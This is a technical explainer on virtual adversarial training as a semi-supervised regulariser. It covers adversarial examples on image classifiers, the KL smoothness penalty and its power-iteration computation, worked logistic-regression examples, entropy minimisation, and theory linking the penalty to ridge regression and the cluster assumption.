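# Virtual Adversarial Training as a Regulariser: Effects on Generalisation and Adversarial Robustness

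## Background: few labels, small input changes and two kinds of error

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as pictures into classes, when only some of the training inputs are labelled with the right class. For each training input, labelled or not, it finds the small change that most alters the model's prediction, then trains the model to predict the same for the changed input as for the original. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) proposed VAT as a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective meant to reduce mistakes on new inputs. The word "adversarial" comes from a related field that studies how attackers fool models with tiny input changes. Reducing ordinary mistakes and resisting such attacks are separate goals, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

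A small image classifier illustrates both goals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all), with values from 0 for blank to 1 for ink. Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability that the digit is, say, a 7. The model gets 1.6% of the images wrong.

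### Training error and test error

Training adjusts the weights until the model does well on the labelled examples. The training error is the share of those examples it gets wrong, and the test error is the share it gets wrong on new examples. The two differ because a training set is a finite sample. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units each until its training error was 0%, and its test error was 1.64%.

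But a small gap between training and test error does not by itself make a classifier good. The same researchers trained a linear model with a very heavy penalty on large weights, and it misclassified 21.2% of the training digits and 20% of the test digits. Its test error was no higher than its training error, but it was a far worse classifier. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) describes the balance between a model too limited to capture the structure in the data and one so flexible that it fits the noise (overfitting). A regulariser restrains a flexible model with a penalty, ideally one that reflects something true about the problem.

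Few labels make the gap wider. Suppose someone has labelled only ten of the 3s and 7s. The classifier has 784 weights, so a vast number of weight settings classify those ten pictures perfectly, including some that rely on a smudge that happens to appear only in the 7s. Ten thousand labelled pictures would rule most of these out. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues tested a small version of this problem, with 16 labelled points along two curves in a 100-dimensional space. Training error fell to zero with and without VAT, but test error on 1,000 new points was clearly lower with VAT. Since both solutions fitted all 16 labels, the difference can be explained by the extra term but not by the labels.

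### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues studied errors on deliberately altered inputs. For every network and image they tried, they found a nearly identical image, hard to tell from the original by eye, that the network misclassified. They called these images adversarial examples. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made the network with 100-unit layers misclassify every training image, while larger random noise, 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data, so the effect is not specific to a single training run.

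Goodfellow and colleagues explained how a model can be 98% accurate and still this fragile, and the 3-versus-7 classifier illustrates their explanation well. Its score is the sum of pixel times weight. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, or the reverse, so that every change moves the score in the same direction. With *n* pixels and an average weight size of *m*, the score moves by ε × *m* × *n*, which is 196*m* for 784 pixels and ε = 0.25. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, these random changes typically move the score by about ε × *m* × √*n*, or 7*m*. The attack therefore moves the score about 28 times as far without changing any pixel by a larger amount.

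The first kind of change raises the real classifier's error from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the digits because each pixel is close to pure ink or pure blank, and a shift of a quarter of the range between them does not carry it past the middle. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states more generally that a small change can flip a linear classifier's decision wherever the score is tiny compared with the length of the weight vector, which is common in high dimensions.

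For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss with respect to the input in place of the weights. The loss is the number that training reduces. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and it needs only one backward pass. At ε = 0.25, a stronger digit network got 89.4% of the altered pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

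Researchers dispute whether near-linear behaviour explains the failures of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network's output bends along a line through input space, and found more bending in the attack direction than in random ones, the reverse of what the linear explanation predicts. VAT does not depend on the answer, because it relies only on the fact that the worst direction does far more damage than a random one.

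### Clean error and robust accuracy

Clean error is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets wrong, and clean accuracy is the share it gets right. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right after a stated attack within a stated perturbation size, ε. A norm measures this size. A bound in the maximum norm limits how much each pixel may change, while a bound in the Euclidean norm limits the overall length of the change.

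Measured robust accuracy is too high when the attack misses some harmful input changes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives an example from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One classifier scored 48.4% under a projected gradient attack (PGD), which took 100 small gradient steps while keeping the change within the allowed size, ε = 4/255. On the same pictures and at the same ε, it scored 42.4% under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks.

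*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into clean error and boundary error, which covers inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of a wrong answer. For the 3-versus-7 classifier, the clean error is 1.6% and the boundary error is 97.4%. A regulariser that halved the clean error and left the boundary error unchanged would be a real improvement in ordinary use, but the classifier would still be wrong on about 98% of attacked pictures.

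Large networks behave the same way. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinarily trained network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy is 0.0% against perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm. The same network reaches 73.46% under common corruptions such as blur and random noise, so resistance to random damage is a poor guide to resistance to attack. Higher clean accuracy may even go with less protection. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) recounts that Su and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet architectures and found the more accurate ones easier to fool.

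Making a network more robust usually lowers its clean accuracy. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 entry, from 2024, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Comparing it with the ordinary network above understates the loss, because it is a much bigger network and was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made a fairer comparison for 186 robust models. Where a figure existed for an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture, the robust model's clean accuracy was lower by 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the norm.

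Some of this loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which clean and robust accuracy provably conflict. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each mostly noise with its mean shifted by η towards the label. Averaging the weak features cancels the noise and gives the right label more than 99% of the time. However, an attacker who may change every feature by 2η can reverse the shifts, making the same average wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The paper proves that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under the attack.

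In experiments on real data, the effect of training on worst-case changes depended on the amount of training data. With few MNIST examples, this training raised clean accuracy, but the benefit shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a loss. The benefit with few examples was weaker on photographs. VAT is meant for settings with few labels, where a penalty on worst-case changes has the best chance of lowering clean error.

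### Three ways to add training points

Data augmentation, adversarial training and consistency regularisation all add auxiliary points to the training objective, made by changing an existing input or generating a new one. They differ in how they choose these points and what output they train the model to give there.

Data augmentation relies on changes that a person knows will not alter an example's label. A 7 shifted two pixels to the left is still a 7, so the shifted copy goes into the training set with the same label. A person has to choose these changes for each task. Mirroring is safe for pictures of cats but not for digits, because a mirrored 7 is not a normal 7.

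Adversarial training takes the labelled 7 and computes the change, within ε, that most increases the loss against the label "7". It then trains the model to classify the changed image as "7". In symbols, it minimises the average of max L(*x* + δ, *y*) over the labelled data, where *x* is the input, *y* its label, L the loss, and the maximum runs over all changes δ no larger than ε. Because this loss depends on *y*, the method needs labelled data. The changed images are useful because they expose errors in the model, although, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, they are not expected to occur naturally.

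Consistency regularisation does not need labels. If a model gives an unlabelled picture a 90% chance of being a 7, the method penalises the model for making a different prediction on an altered copy. The alteration can be a shift, random noise or, as in VAT, a worst-case change.

VAT measures the difference between the two predictions with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two lists of class probabilities *p* and *q*, this is the sum over the classes of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*), which is zero when the lists agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the model gives the original picture 0.9 for "7" and 0.1 for "3", and the altered copy 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. If the copy gets 0.2 and 0.8 instead, which changes the answer to "3", the divergence is 1.146. The order of the lists matters, and swapping the original and the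 copy in the first example gives 0.311. The formula doesn't use the true class, so a model that mistakes a 3 for a 7 incurs no penalty if its predictions stay the same under small changes to the picture.

### What unlabelled points can contribute

A penalty that never uses a label can lower clean error only if the positions of the unlabelled points carry information about the classes. The usual assumption, called the cluster assumption, is that points that are close together or in the same cluster mostly share a class. In a survey of semi-supervised learning (learning from labelled and unlabelled data together), van Engelen and Hoos (2020) connect the field's main assumptions to this one. Qi and Luo (2019), in *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era*, explain that a model should therefore predict smoothly under small transformations and keep its decision boundary, where its predicted class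 changes, out of regions dense with data.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, show the mechanism on a toy problem with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training the decision boundary ran through the clusters, so the model assigned different classes to points in the same cluster. The penalty was largest at points next to the boundary. As training went on, the boundary moved away from these points, and the model came to assign each cluster the class of the labelled points inside it.

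The penalty fails when the classes do not follow the clusters. For example, the task on the same pictures of 3s and 7s could be to tell whether the writer used a thick pen or a thin one. The pictures still form two clusters, one for each digit, but the correct boundary now cuts through the dense middle of both. The penalty pushes the boundary into the empty space between the clusters, where it separates 3s from 7s. If thick and thin pens are equally common for both digits, the classifier is wrong about half the time, and adding unlabelled pictures only strengthens the push towards the wrong boundary.

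### From training with noise to VAT

The earliest precursor of the penalty is training with random noise. By the early 1990s experimenters knew that adding noise to a network's inputs during training could improve its results on new data, and Bishop worked out why. He added to each input a small random vector with mean zero and variance σ² in every coordinate, expanded the network's output as a Taylor series, and averaged over the noise. The first-order terms vanish because the noise averages to zero, leaving the ordinary squared error plus σ² times a second term. That term contains the squared slopes of the output with respect to the input and a part with second derivatives. Bishop showed that, to this order in the noise, the second-derivative part vanishes at the minimum. Training with a little noise therefore amounts to training without it while penalising steep slopes.

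That penalty sums the squared slopes over all input directions with equal weight, so a digit network could be nearly flat in most of its 784 directions, steep in one, and still have a low total. Adversarial examples change the input along such steep directions. Szegedy and colleagues argued in 2013 that random deformations are an inefficient way to cover the surroundings of a training point, and proposed searching for the model's failures and training on those. Their two-layer network reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.6% with only a penalty on the weights, but finding each adversarial example required a computationally intensive optimisation.

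In 2014, the fast gradient sign method removed most of the computation needed to generate adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues could then generate new ones at every training step, which reduced a digit classifier's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left that error at 86.2%. Adversarial training also reduced error on clean images, but only from 0.94% to 0.84%.

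All of this still required labels. Other researchers were already using unlabelled points by penalising changes in a network's output under random noise. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues combined the two approaches. They still searched for a worst direction, but measured its effect against the model's current prediction instead of a true label, which is why they called the direction "virtual". They could therefore find a worst direction for every unlabelled picture too. For a neural network, computing the penalty's gradient took at most three forward and three backward passes per training step.

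## The virtual adversarial objective and how it is computed

VAT differs from adversarial training in one term. Write *p*(*x*) for the list of class probabilities that a model gives at input *x*. At a labelled input, adversarial training minimises

KL( *q* ‖ *p*(*x* + *r*) ),

where *q* is the true distribution of the label at *x*, and *r* is whichever change of length at most ε makes the divergence largest. Nobody knows *q*. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a list that has 1 for the observed label and 0 for every other class. The divergence then reduces to −ln of the probability that the model gives the observed label at the moved point, which is the ordinary training loss there.

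An unlabelled input has no observed label to build that list from. Miyato and colleagues put the model's own current prediction there instead. If *t* (for target) stands for that prediction, the smoothness penalty at *x* is

penalty(*x*) = the largest value of KL( *t* ‖ *p*(*x* + *r*) ) over all *r* with ‖*r*‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖*r*‖ is the Euclidean length of the change. The full objective is

labelled loss + α × (average penalty over all points, labelled and unlabelled).

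The labelled loss is the average negative natural log of the probability the model assigns to the correct class, over the labelled points only. The coefficient α sets the weight of the penalty.

Miyato and colleagues justify the substitution by arguing that the model's prediction should be close to *q* when there are many labelled points. This argument is weakest when there are few labels, which is when people most want to use VAT. The cluster assumption is a better justification. If it holds, the penalty can work even when *t* is wrong, because a labelled point anywhere in a cluster can correct the predictions for its neighbours.

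The penalty depends only on the model's output probabilities, so two networks that compute the same function have the same penalty even if their weights differ. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights can differ between two such networks.

### Finding the worst direction

Adversarial training can find its *r* with a single gradient because the loss against the label has a non-zero slope at *x*. This does not work for VAT, because the two predictions agree at *r* = 0, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Computed directly, the gradient is −Σ *p*ₖ∇ln *p*ₖ, summed over the classes *k*. This equals −Σ ∇*p*ₖ, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

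With no slope to follow, the curvature decides which way the divergence rises fastest. For small *r*,

KL( *t* ‖ *p*(*x* + *r*) ) ≈ ½ *r*ᵀ*H**r*,

where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to *r* at *r* = 0. An eigenvector of *H* is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Among all changes of length ε, the one along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, gives the largest value of *r*ᵀ*H**r*. So the worst change is ε times that unit eigenvector, and the penalty is about ½ε²λ₁.

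*H* is a Fisher information matrix, Σ *p*ₖ*g*ₖ*g*ₖᵀ, where *g*ₖ is the gradient of ln *p*ₖ with respect to the input. Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016), in *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others*, used this identity to show that VAT penalises the matrix's largest eigenvalue. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) used the corresponding eigenvector to attack classifiers.

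Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* that this form also limits the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions in which it is non-zero, to at most the number of classes. The probability-weighted gradients sum to zero, which lowers the limit by one. A CIFAR-10 colour photograph has 3,072 input values and ten possible classes, so to second order the prediction can change along at most nine independent directions.

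*H* would have 3,072 × 3,072, or about 9.4 million, entries for every photograph, and the time needed to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the input size. VAT avoids building *H* by using two standard numerical methods.

The first is power iteration, which starts from a random unit vector *d*, multiplies it by *H*, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the part of *d* along the leading eigenvector by λ₁ and every other part by less, so *d* turns towards the leading eigenvector. This fails only if the starting vector is exactly perpendicular to that eigenvector, which practically never happens with a random draw. The larger the ratio of λ₁ to the next eigenvalue, λ₂, the faster the process converges. Miyato and colleagues found one iteration enough on their benchmarks and inferred that this ratio was very large, but warn that other datasets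 and models may need more.

The other method approximates the product *Hd* by a finite difference, without computing *H*. It takes the gradient of the divergence at *r* = ξ*d*, where ξ is small, subtracts the gradient at *r* = 0, and divides by ξ. The gradient at *r* = 0 is zero, and the division by ξ has no effect once the result is rescaled to length 1, so the method needs only one gradient, evaluated at *x* + ξ*d*. Miyato and colleagues noted in their 2015 paper that an exact method for computing *Hd* already existed, but they did not use it because it was awkward to implement in some deep-learning software of the time.

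The exact leading eigenvector of *H* can also be computed when there are few classes. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) replaces power iteration with a small matrix that has one row and one column per class. This matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as *H*, and a single multiplication turns its leading eigenvector into that of *H*. With ten classes, the method decomposes a 10 × 10 matrix, but building that matrix takes ten backward passes, one for the gradient of each class's log-probability, where VAT's approximation uses one. Wei and colleagues use VAT's direction on labelled data and train on the moved points with their true labels instead of VAT's target.

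### The algorithm and its cost

One training step of VAT, with *K* power iterations, goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled points for the labelled loss, and a batch from all points, labelled and unlabelled, for the penalty.
2. Run the model on each penalty point *x* and store its prediction as *t*.
3. Draw a random unit vector *d* for each of these points.
4. Run the model on *x* + ξ*d*, compute the divergence from *t*, and backpropagate it to the input. Rescale the resulting gradient to length 1 and make it the new *d*. Do this *K* times.
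5. Set *r* = ε*d*.
6. Run the model on *x* + *r*, average the divergences from *t* over the batch, and backpropagate to the weights, treating *t* and *r* as constants.
7. Add α times this gradient to the gradient of the labelled loss, and update the weights.

Each training step takes *K* + 2 backpropagations: *K* to find the direction, one for the penalty and one for the labelled loss. With *K* = 1 the total is three, and Miyato and colleagues estimate that the method needs at most three times the computation of ordinary training. This estimate applies when both terms use batches of the same size. In their experiments on photographs, each step used 32 labelled images and 128 images for the penalty. Counted per image, a step therefore takes 32 + 2 × 128 = 288 backpropagations, nine times as many as the labelled loss alone. This is still much less computation than the multi-step searches in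 attack-resistant training need.

Treating *t* and *r* as constants began as a practical fix. Both depend on the weights, so the exact gradient of the penalty would include terms for how they change. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues included the term for *r* and found it so volatile that the penalty stopped working as a regulariser. Dropping it improved test results, and holding *t* constant improved them further. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) describes the same choice, in which the gradient flows only through the altered copy, as typical of consistency regularisation.

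The procedure has hardly changed since. *CPDA* (2026) adds the penalty in its original form to a method that adapts a time-series classifier to a new source of data without new labels. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) uses the same eigenvector, power iteration and finite difference to make altered copies of radio signals.

### A worked example with two inputs

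Logistic regression with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let the score be 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *b*, where *b* is a constant, and let *p* be the probability of class 1, obtained by applying the logistic function to the score. The weight vector is *w* = (3, 1), with squared length 9 + 1 = 10. Take a point where the model predicts *p* = 0.8, and let ε = 0.1.

For logistic regression the Hessian is *H* = *p*(1 − *p*)*ww*ᵀ. Here *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.16, so the rows of *H* are (1.44, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.16). The leading eigenvector is in the direction of *w*, (0.95, 0.32), with eigenvalue 0.16 × 10 = 1.6. The other eigenvalue is zero, because moving at right angles to *w* leaves the score unchanged. The penalty is about ½ × 0.01 × 1.6 = 0.008.

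Power iteration finds the dominant eigenvector of *H* in one step. Starting from *d* = (0, 1), the product *Hd* is (0.48, 0.16), which is parallel to (3, 1). One step is enough in any two-class model because *H* has only one non-zero eigenvalue.

Now repeat the calculation at a point on the decision boundary and at one far from it.

| Prediction *p* | Distance to the boundary | λ₁ | Penalty, worst direction | Average penalty, random direction |
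|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.0125 | 0.00625 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 1.6 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 1.45 | 0.099 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 |

The weights are the same in all three rows, but the penalty at the boundary is 25 times the penalty at the confident point. So although the penalty is averaged over thousands of unlabelled points, it acts mainly on the few at the boundary.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also separates VAT from a penalty on the weights. Doubling the weights and *b* leaves the boundary where it was. At the point with *p* = 0.99, *p*(1 − *p*) falls about a hundredfold while the squared length of *w* only quadruples, so the VAT penalty drops from 0.0005 to about 0.00002. At a point on the boundary, it quadruples. A steep change in the prediction therefore adds little to the VAT penalty if it happens where there are no data.

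### The worst direction against a random one

Random perturbation training (RPT) uses the same objective but skips the power iteration (*K* = 0 in the algorithm above), which saves one backpropagation per step. The perturbation *r* has length ε and a random direction. Miyato and colleagues introduced RPT as a comparison to measure how much choosing the direction helps.

To second order, RPT's average penalty is ½ε² times the average eigenvalue of *H*, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the number of inputs. VAT's penalty is ½ε²λ₁. Abbas and colleagues connect the sum to Bishop's work on training with noise. If the model outputs numbers with Gaussian noise around them, the sum is proportional to the sum of squared slopes, the quantity Bishop found. In the two-input example, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0, so their average is 0.8 and the average penalty is 0.004, half of VAT's worst-case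 penalty.

The gap between the worst-case penalty and RPT's average penalty widens as inputs gain dimensions. If a logistic regression has 784 inputs and its weight vector still has squared length 10, the worst-case penalty at *p* = 0.8 remains 0.008. Only one eigenvalue is non-zero, so averaging over 784 directions reduces RPT's penalty to about 0.00001. This 784-fold gap matches the attack's 28-fold advantage over random changes on the 3-versus-7 classifier, because the divergence grows with the square of the change in score and 28² = 784. For a ten-class CIFAR-10 model, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero, so their average is at least 341 times smaller than λ₁.

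RPT can offset its smaller penalty with a larger α or larger random perturbations. Miyato and colleagues allowed for this when they tuned the methods on fully labelled MNIST, searching perturbation sizes up to 50 for RPT and up to 5 for VAT. A larger α doesn't remove the randomness, though. In the two-input example, a random direction gives a penalty anywhere between 0 and 0.008, depending on its angle to *w*. With many inputs, nearly all random directions give a penalty near zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite a bound under which the chance that a random direction aligns with a fixed one, to any given degree, falls exponentially with the dimension. RPT's gradient is therefore noisier than VAT's, as well as weaker for a given ε.

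Miyato and colleagues also argue that penalising the largest eigenvalue is better than penalising the sum of the eigenvalues, since the sum also penalises directions in which the model is already flat. This argument is weaker when the eigenvalues are similar, because the worst direction is then little worse than the rest. It is also a claim about test error, which can't be established from the curvature alone, and the benchmark experiments later test it directly.

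### Perturbation size and penalty weight

VAT has two main settings, α and ε. For small ε they are nearly interchangeable, because the penalty adds about ½αε²λ₁ to the objective, so doubling ε has about the same effect as quadrupling α. At the point with *p* = 0.8, the penalty's exact contribution is 0.036 for ε = 0.2 and α = 1, and 0.034 for ε = 0.1 and α = 4.

The equivalence fails once ε is comparable to the distance from a point to the decision boundary, which is 0.44 here. With ε = 1, the worst change moves the point across the boundary, where the prediction is 0.14, and the exact penalty is 1.08. With ε = 0.1 and α = 100, the penalty is only 0.85 and the moved point stays on its original side. So ε sets how far around each point the model has to be consistent, and α only scales the penalty for inconsistency. Abbas and colleagues draw the same distinction for random noise, where a low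 noise level emphasises local, nearly linear behaviour and a high one brings in the curved behaviour further away.

Miyato and colleagues fixed α at 1 in their benchmark comparisons and tuned only ε. Oliver and colleagues tuned both and chose α = 0.3, with ε = 6 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They attribute the difference in ε to how each dataset's inputs are scaled. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the input scaling, and reusing one from another dataset is risky. The remaining settings matter less. Both groups used ξ = 10⁻⁶, and *K* = 1 is the usual choice.

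### Which way along the eigenvector

The second-order approximation gives *r* and −*r* the same penalty, and power iteration returns one or the other depending on the random starting vector. The exact divergence differs between them. In the example with *p* = 0.8, moving the input 0.1 towards the decision boundary lowers the prediction to 0.745, a divergence of 0.0085, while moving it 0.1 away raises the prediction to 0.846, a divergence of 0.0075.

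Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, proved that for logistic regression with small enough ε, the perturbation that maximises the divergence always moves a point towards the decision boundary. Standard VAT chooses the opposite direction about half the time. The paper fixes this by computing the divergence for both signs of the perturbation and keeping the sign that gives the larger value, which needs extra forward passes but no extra backpropagation.

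The sign matters more than the small gap between 0.0085 and 0.0075 suggests, because VAT holds *t* constant. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the constant *b* is then the copy's prediction minus the original's. For a copy moved towards the boundary this is 0.745 − 0.8 = −0.055, so training raises *b* and makes the model more confident at both the original point and the copy. For a copy moved away it is +0.046, and training lowers *b*. With random signs the two gradients nearly cancel, leaving an average of about −0.005, which is also the slope of ½ε²λ₁. With the corrected sign they don't cancel, and the penalty pushes the model towards confident predictions about ten times as hard.

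The sign also makes VAT differ from adversarial training at points the model gets wrong. If the true class of the point with *p* = 0.8 is class 0, adversarial training moves the point further from the boundary and trains the model to answer "class 0" there. Sign-corrected VAT moves the same point towards the boundary and trains the model to keep answering "class 1".

### Entropy minimisation

Miyato and colleagues added entropy minimisation to VAT for their experiments on photographs. The entropy of a prediction, −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ over the classes, measures how undecided it is. For two classes, it is 0.69 at a prediction of 0.5, 0.50 at 0.8 and 0.06 at 0.99. Entropy minimisation adds the average entropy over all training points to the objective, which directly pushes predictions towards certainty without specifying the class.

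The idea comes from Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004). They observed that ordinary training ignores unlabelled points. An unlabelled point could belong to any class, and the class probabilities add up to 1 under every model, so the point gives no reason to prefer one model over another. To make use of unlabelled points, they assumed that the classes overlap little, in which case a model should rarely be undecided about a point's class.

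They tested the term on logistic regression with 50 inputs and two bell-shaped clusters, one per class, in 75 combinations of class overlap and numbers of labelled and unlabelled points. Average test error was 14.1% with the entropy term, 14.9% with the labelled points alone and 10.4% when every point had a label. The term therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between training on the labelled points alone and training with every label. It helped most when the clusters were well separated. They also tested a class boundary that cut each cluster in half, like the thick-pen and thin-pen task. Cross-validation on the labelled data set the weight of the entropy term close to zero, and the error matched that of training on the labelled points alone. A penalty that relies on the cluster assumption does little harm when there are enough labels to show that the assumption is false.

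Entropy minimisation alone can fail badly in flexible models. Grandvalet and Bengio warned that the entropy term breaks down for "wiggly" functions that change abruptly between data points, so they added a smoothness constraint. Oliver and colleagues reproduced the failure with a small network on two interlocking crescents of points. The network reached near-zero entropy by scaling up its outputs until it was extremely confident at every point, but it classified poorly because its boundary wound between individual unlabelled points and cut through both crescents.

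VAT supplies the missing constraint, because a boundary that passes between neighbouring points lies within ε of many of them, and each of those points incurs a large penalty. Entropy minimisation helps in return, because VAT alone does not penalise a prediction that is constant but uncertain over a whole cluster. The two terms need separate weights. Oliver and colleagues multiplied the entropy term by 0.06, while Miyato and colleagues added it at full weight.

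### A model that predicts the same everywhere

A model that ignores its input makes the same prediction at *x* and at *x* + *r* for every *r*, so it has no worst direction and its penalty is zero, the lowest possible value, for any ε. *MUSCLE* (2020) points out that this problem applies to consistency regularisation in general, since without labels a network can bring the loss to zero by giving every input the same prediction. Entropy minimisation doesn't prevent this, because a model that answers "7" with complete certainty for every picture also has zero entropy.

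Only the labelled loss rules such models out. In the logistic example, if the model gives each labelled point's true class a probability of 0.8, its labelled loss is 0.22. A constant model that always predicts 0.5 has a labelled loss of 0.69. Its penalty is lower by about 0.008 per point, so α would have to exceed about 59 for the constant model to have the lower objective. A model that always predicts "7" with certainty has an infinite labelled loss if even one labelled example is a 3.

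Training also starts close to the constant solution. Miyato and colleagues observed in 2015 that the penalty is nearly zero at first, because an untrained network gives almost the same undecided prediction everywhere. The penalty has little to smooth until the labelled loss makes predictions differ between inputs. Oliver and colleagues built this order into their schedule by raising the penalty's weight gradually from zero to its full value over the first 200,000 of 500,000 updates.

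With very few labels, a network can fit the labelled examples and still put the decision boundary in the wrong place. For example, it can fit five labelled 3s by predicting "3" in a small region around each and "7" everywhere else. The penalty for this is large only if unlabelled pictures lie within about ε of the edges of those regions. In that case, the loss is lowest when the network predicts "3" throughout the cluster. The isolated regions incur almost no penalty if the pictures are too sparse.

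*MUSCLE* guards against constant predictions without using labels by rewarding mutual information between the predictions for two versions of the same input. This quantity is high when the two predictions agree and the predictions as a whole are spread evenly over the classes, and it is zero when every prediction is the same. The method assumes that the classes are about equally common in the unlabelled data, and it doesn't identify which cluster contains the 3s.

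## Theory: when smoothing around unlabelled points lowers ordinary error

For linear regression, the VAT penalty has an exact formula, and unlabelled points contribute nothing to it. Linear regression predicts a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, as a weighted sum of the inputs, β·*x*. Suppose the model treats the noise around that number as Gaussian with variance σ². Its prediction at *x* is then a bell curve centred at β·*x*, and the KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is the squared distance between their centres, divided by 2σ². Moving the input by *r* shifts the centre by β·*r*. Among changes of length at most ε, the one along β shifts it furthest, by ε‖β‖, so

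penalty(*x*) = ε²‖β‖² / (2σ²).

The input *x* has dropped out. The penalty is the same at a labelled point, at an unlabelled point and at a point far from any data, so a million unlabelled points leave the objective as it was. The labelled loss is the average squared residual (the gap between the observed and predicted number) divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Multiplying the whole objective by 2σ² gives

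average squared residual + αε²‖β‖².

This is ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weights. Miyato and colleagues gave this example in 2015 and warned that the match fails if, for example, each coefficient is written as the cube of a parameter, because an ordinary weight penalty then applies to the parameters rather than the coefficients.

The worst direction has no advantage over random ones here either. With *d* input dimensions, RPT's average penalty is VAT's divided by *d*, so multiplying α by *d* makes the two equal.

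Adversarial training keeps the label in play. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that its loss at each point is

(|residual| + ε‖β‖)²,

because the adversary can shift the prediction by ε‖β‖ and always shifts it away from the observed value. With a residual of 0.5, ε = 0.1 and β = (3, 1), this is 0.67, while the squared residual plus the ridge term (α = 1) is 0.35. The difference is the cross term 2ε|residual|‖β‖, which VAT lacks.

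The cross term changes the solution. With more weights than data points and ε below a threshold, adversarial training returns exactly the smallest weights that fit every training point, which ridge regression only approaches as its penalty goes to zero. When ε is above a second threshold, adversarial training sets every weight to zero. For changes bounded in the maximum norm, Ribeiro and colleagues also prove an error bound in which the choice of ε does not depend on how noisy the data are. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to kernel methods, which fit curves by applying a linear model to transformed inputs, called features. In kernel ridge regression, by contrast, the penalty weight has to be tuned to the noise.

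Their kernel loss has the same form as the linear one because the adversary perturbs the features rather than the inputs. A VAT penalty on these perturbations would also be the same at every point, even though the fitted function is curved. Unlabelled points therefore matter only when perturbations of the same size change the prediction by different amounts at different points. This happens in logistic regression, where the penalty is largest at the decision boundary, and in neural networks.

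### From local agreement to whole clusters

Kim and colleagues proved a theorem based on the cluster assumption. An input is clear here if one class is more probable there than any other by at least a fixed margin, and δ is the share of inputs that are not clear. Their classifier is the one with the fewest errors on *n* labelled points among those whose answers change least often under small moves around clear inputs. If δ and the moves are small enough, this classifier agrees with the best possible one on at least 1 − δ of inputs, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in *n*.

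The rate is fast because labels are needed only to determine the class of each connected region. A classifier whose answer never changes under small moves of the input gives the same answer throughout such a region. With two equally common clusters and ten random labels, the chance that some cluster has no label is about 0.2%. With ten equally common clusters and 100 labels, it is about 0.03%.

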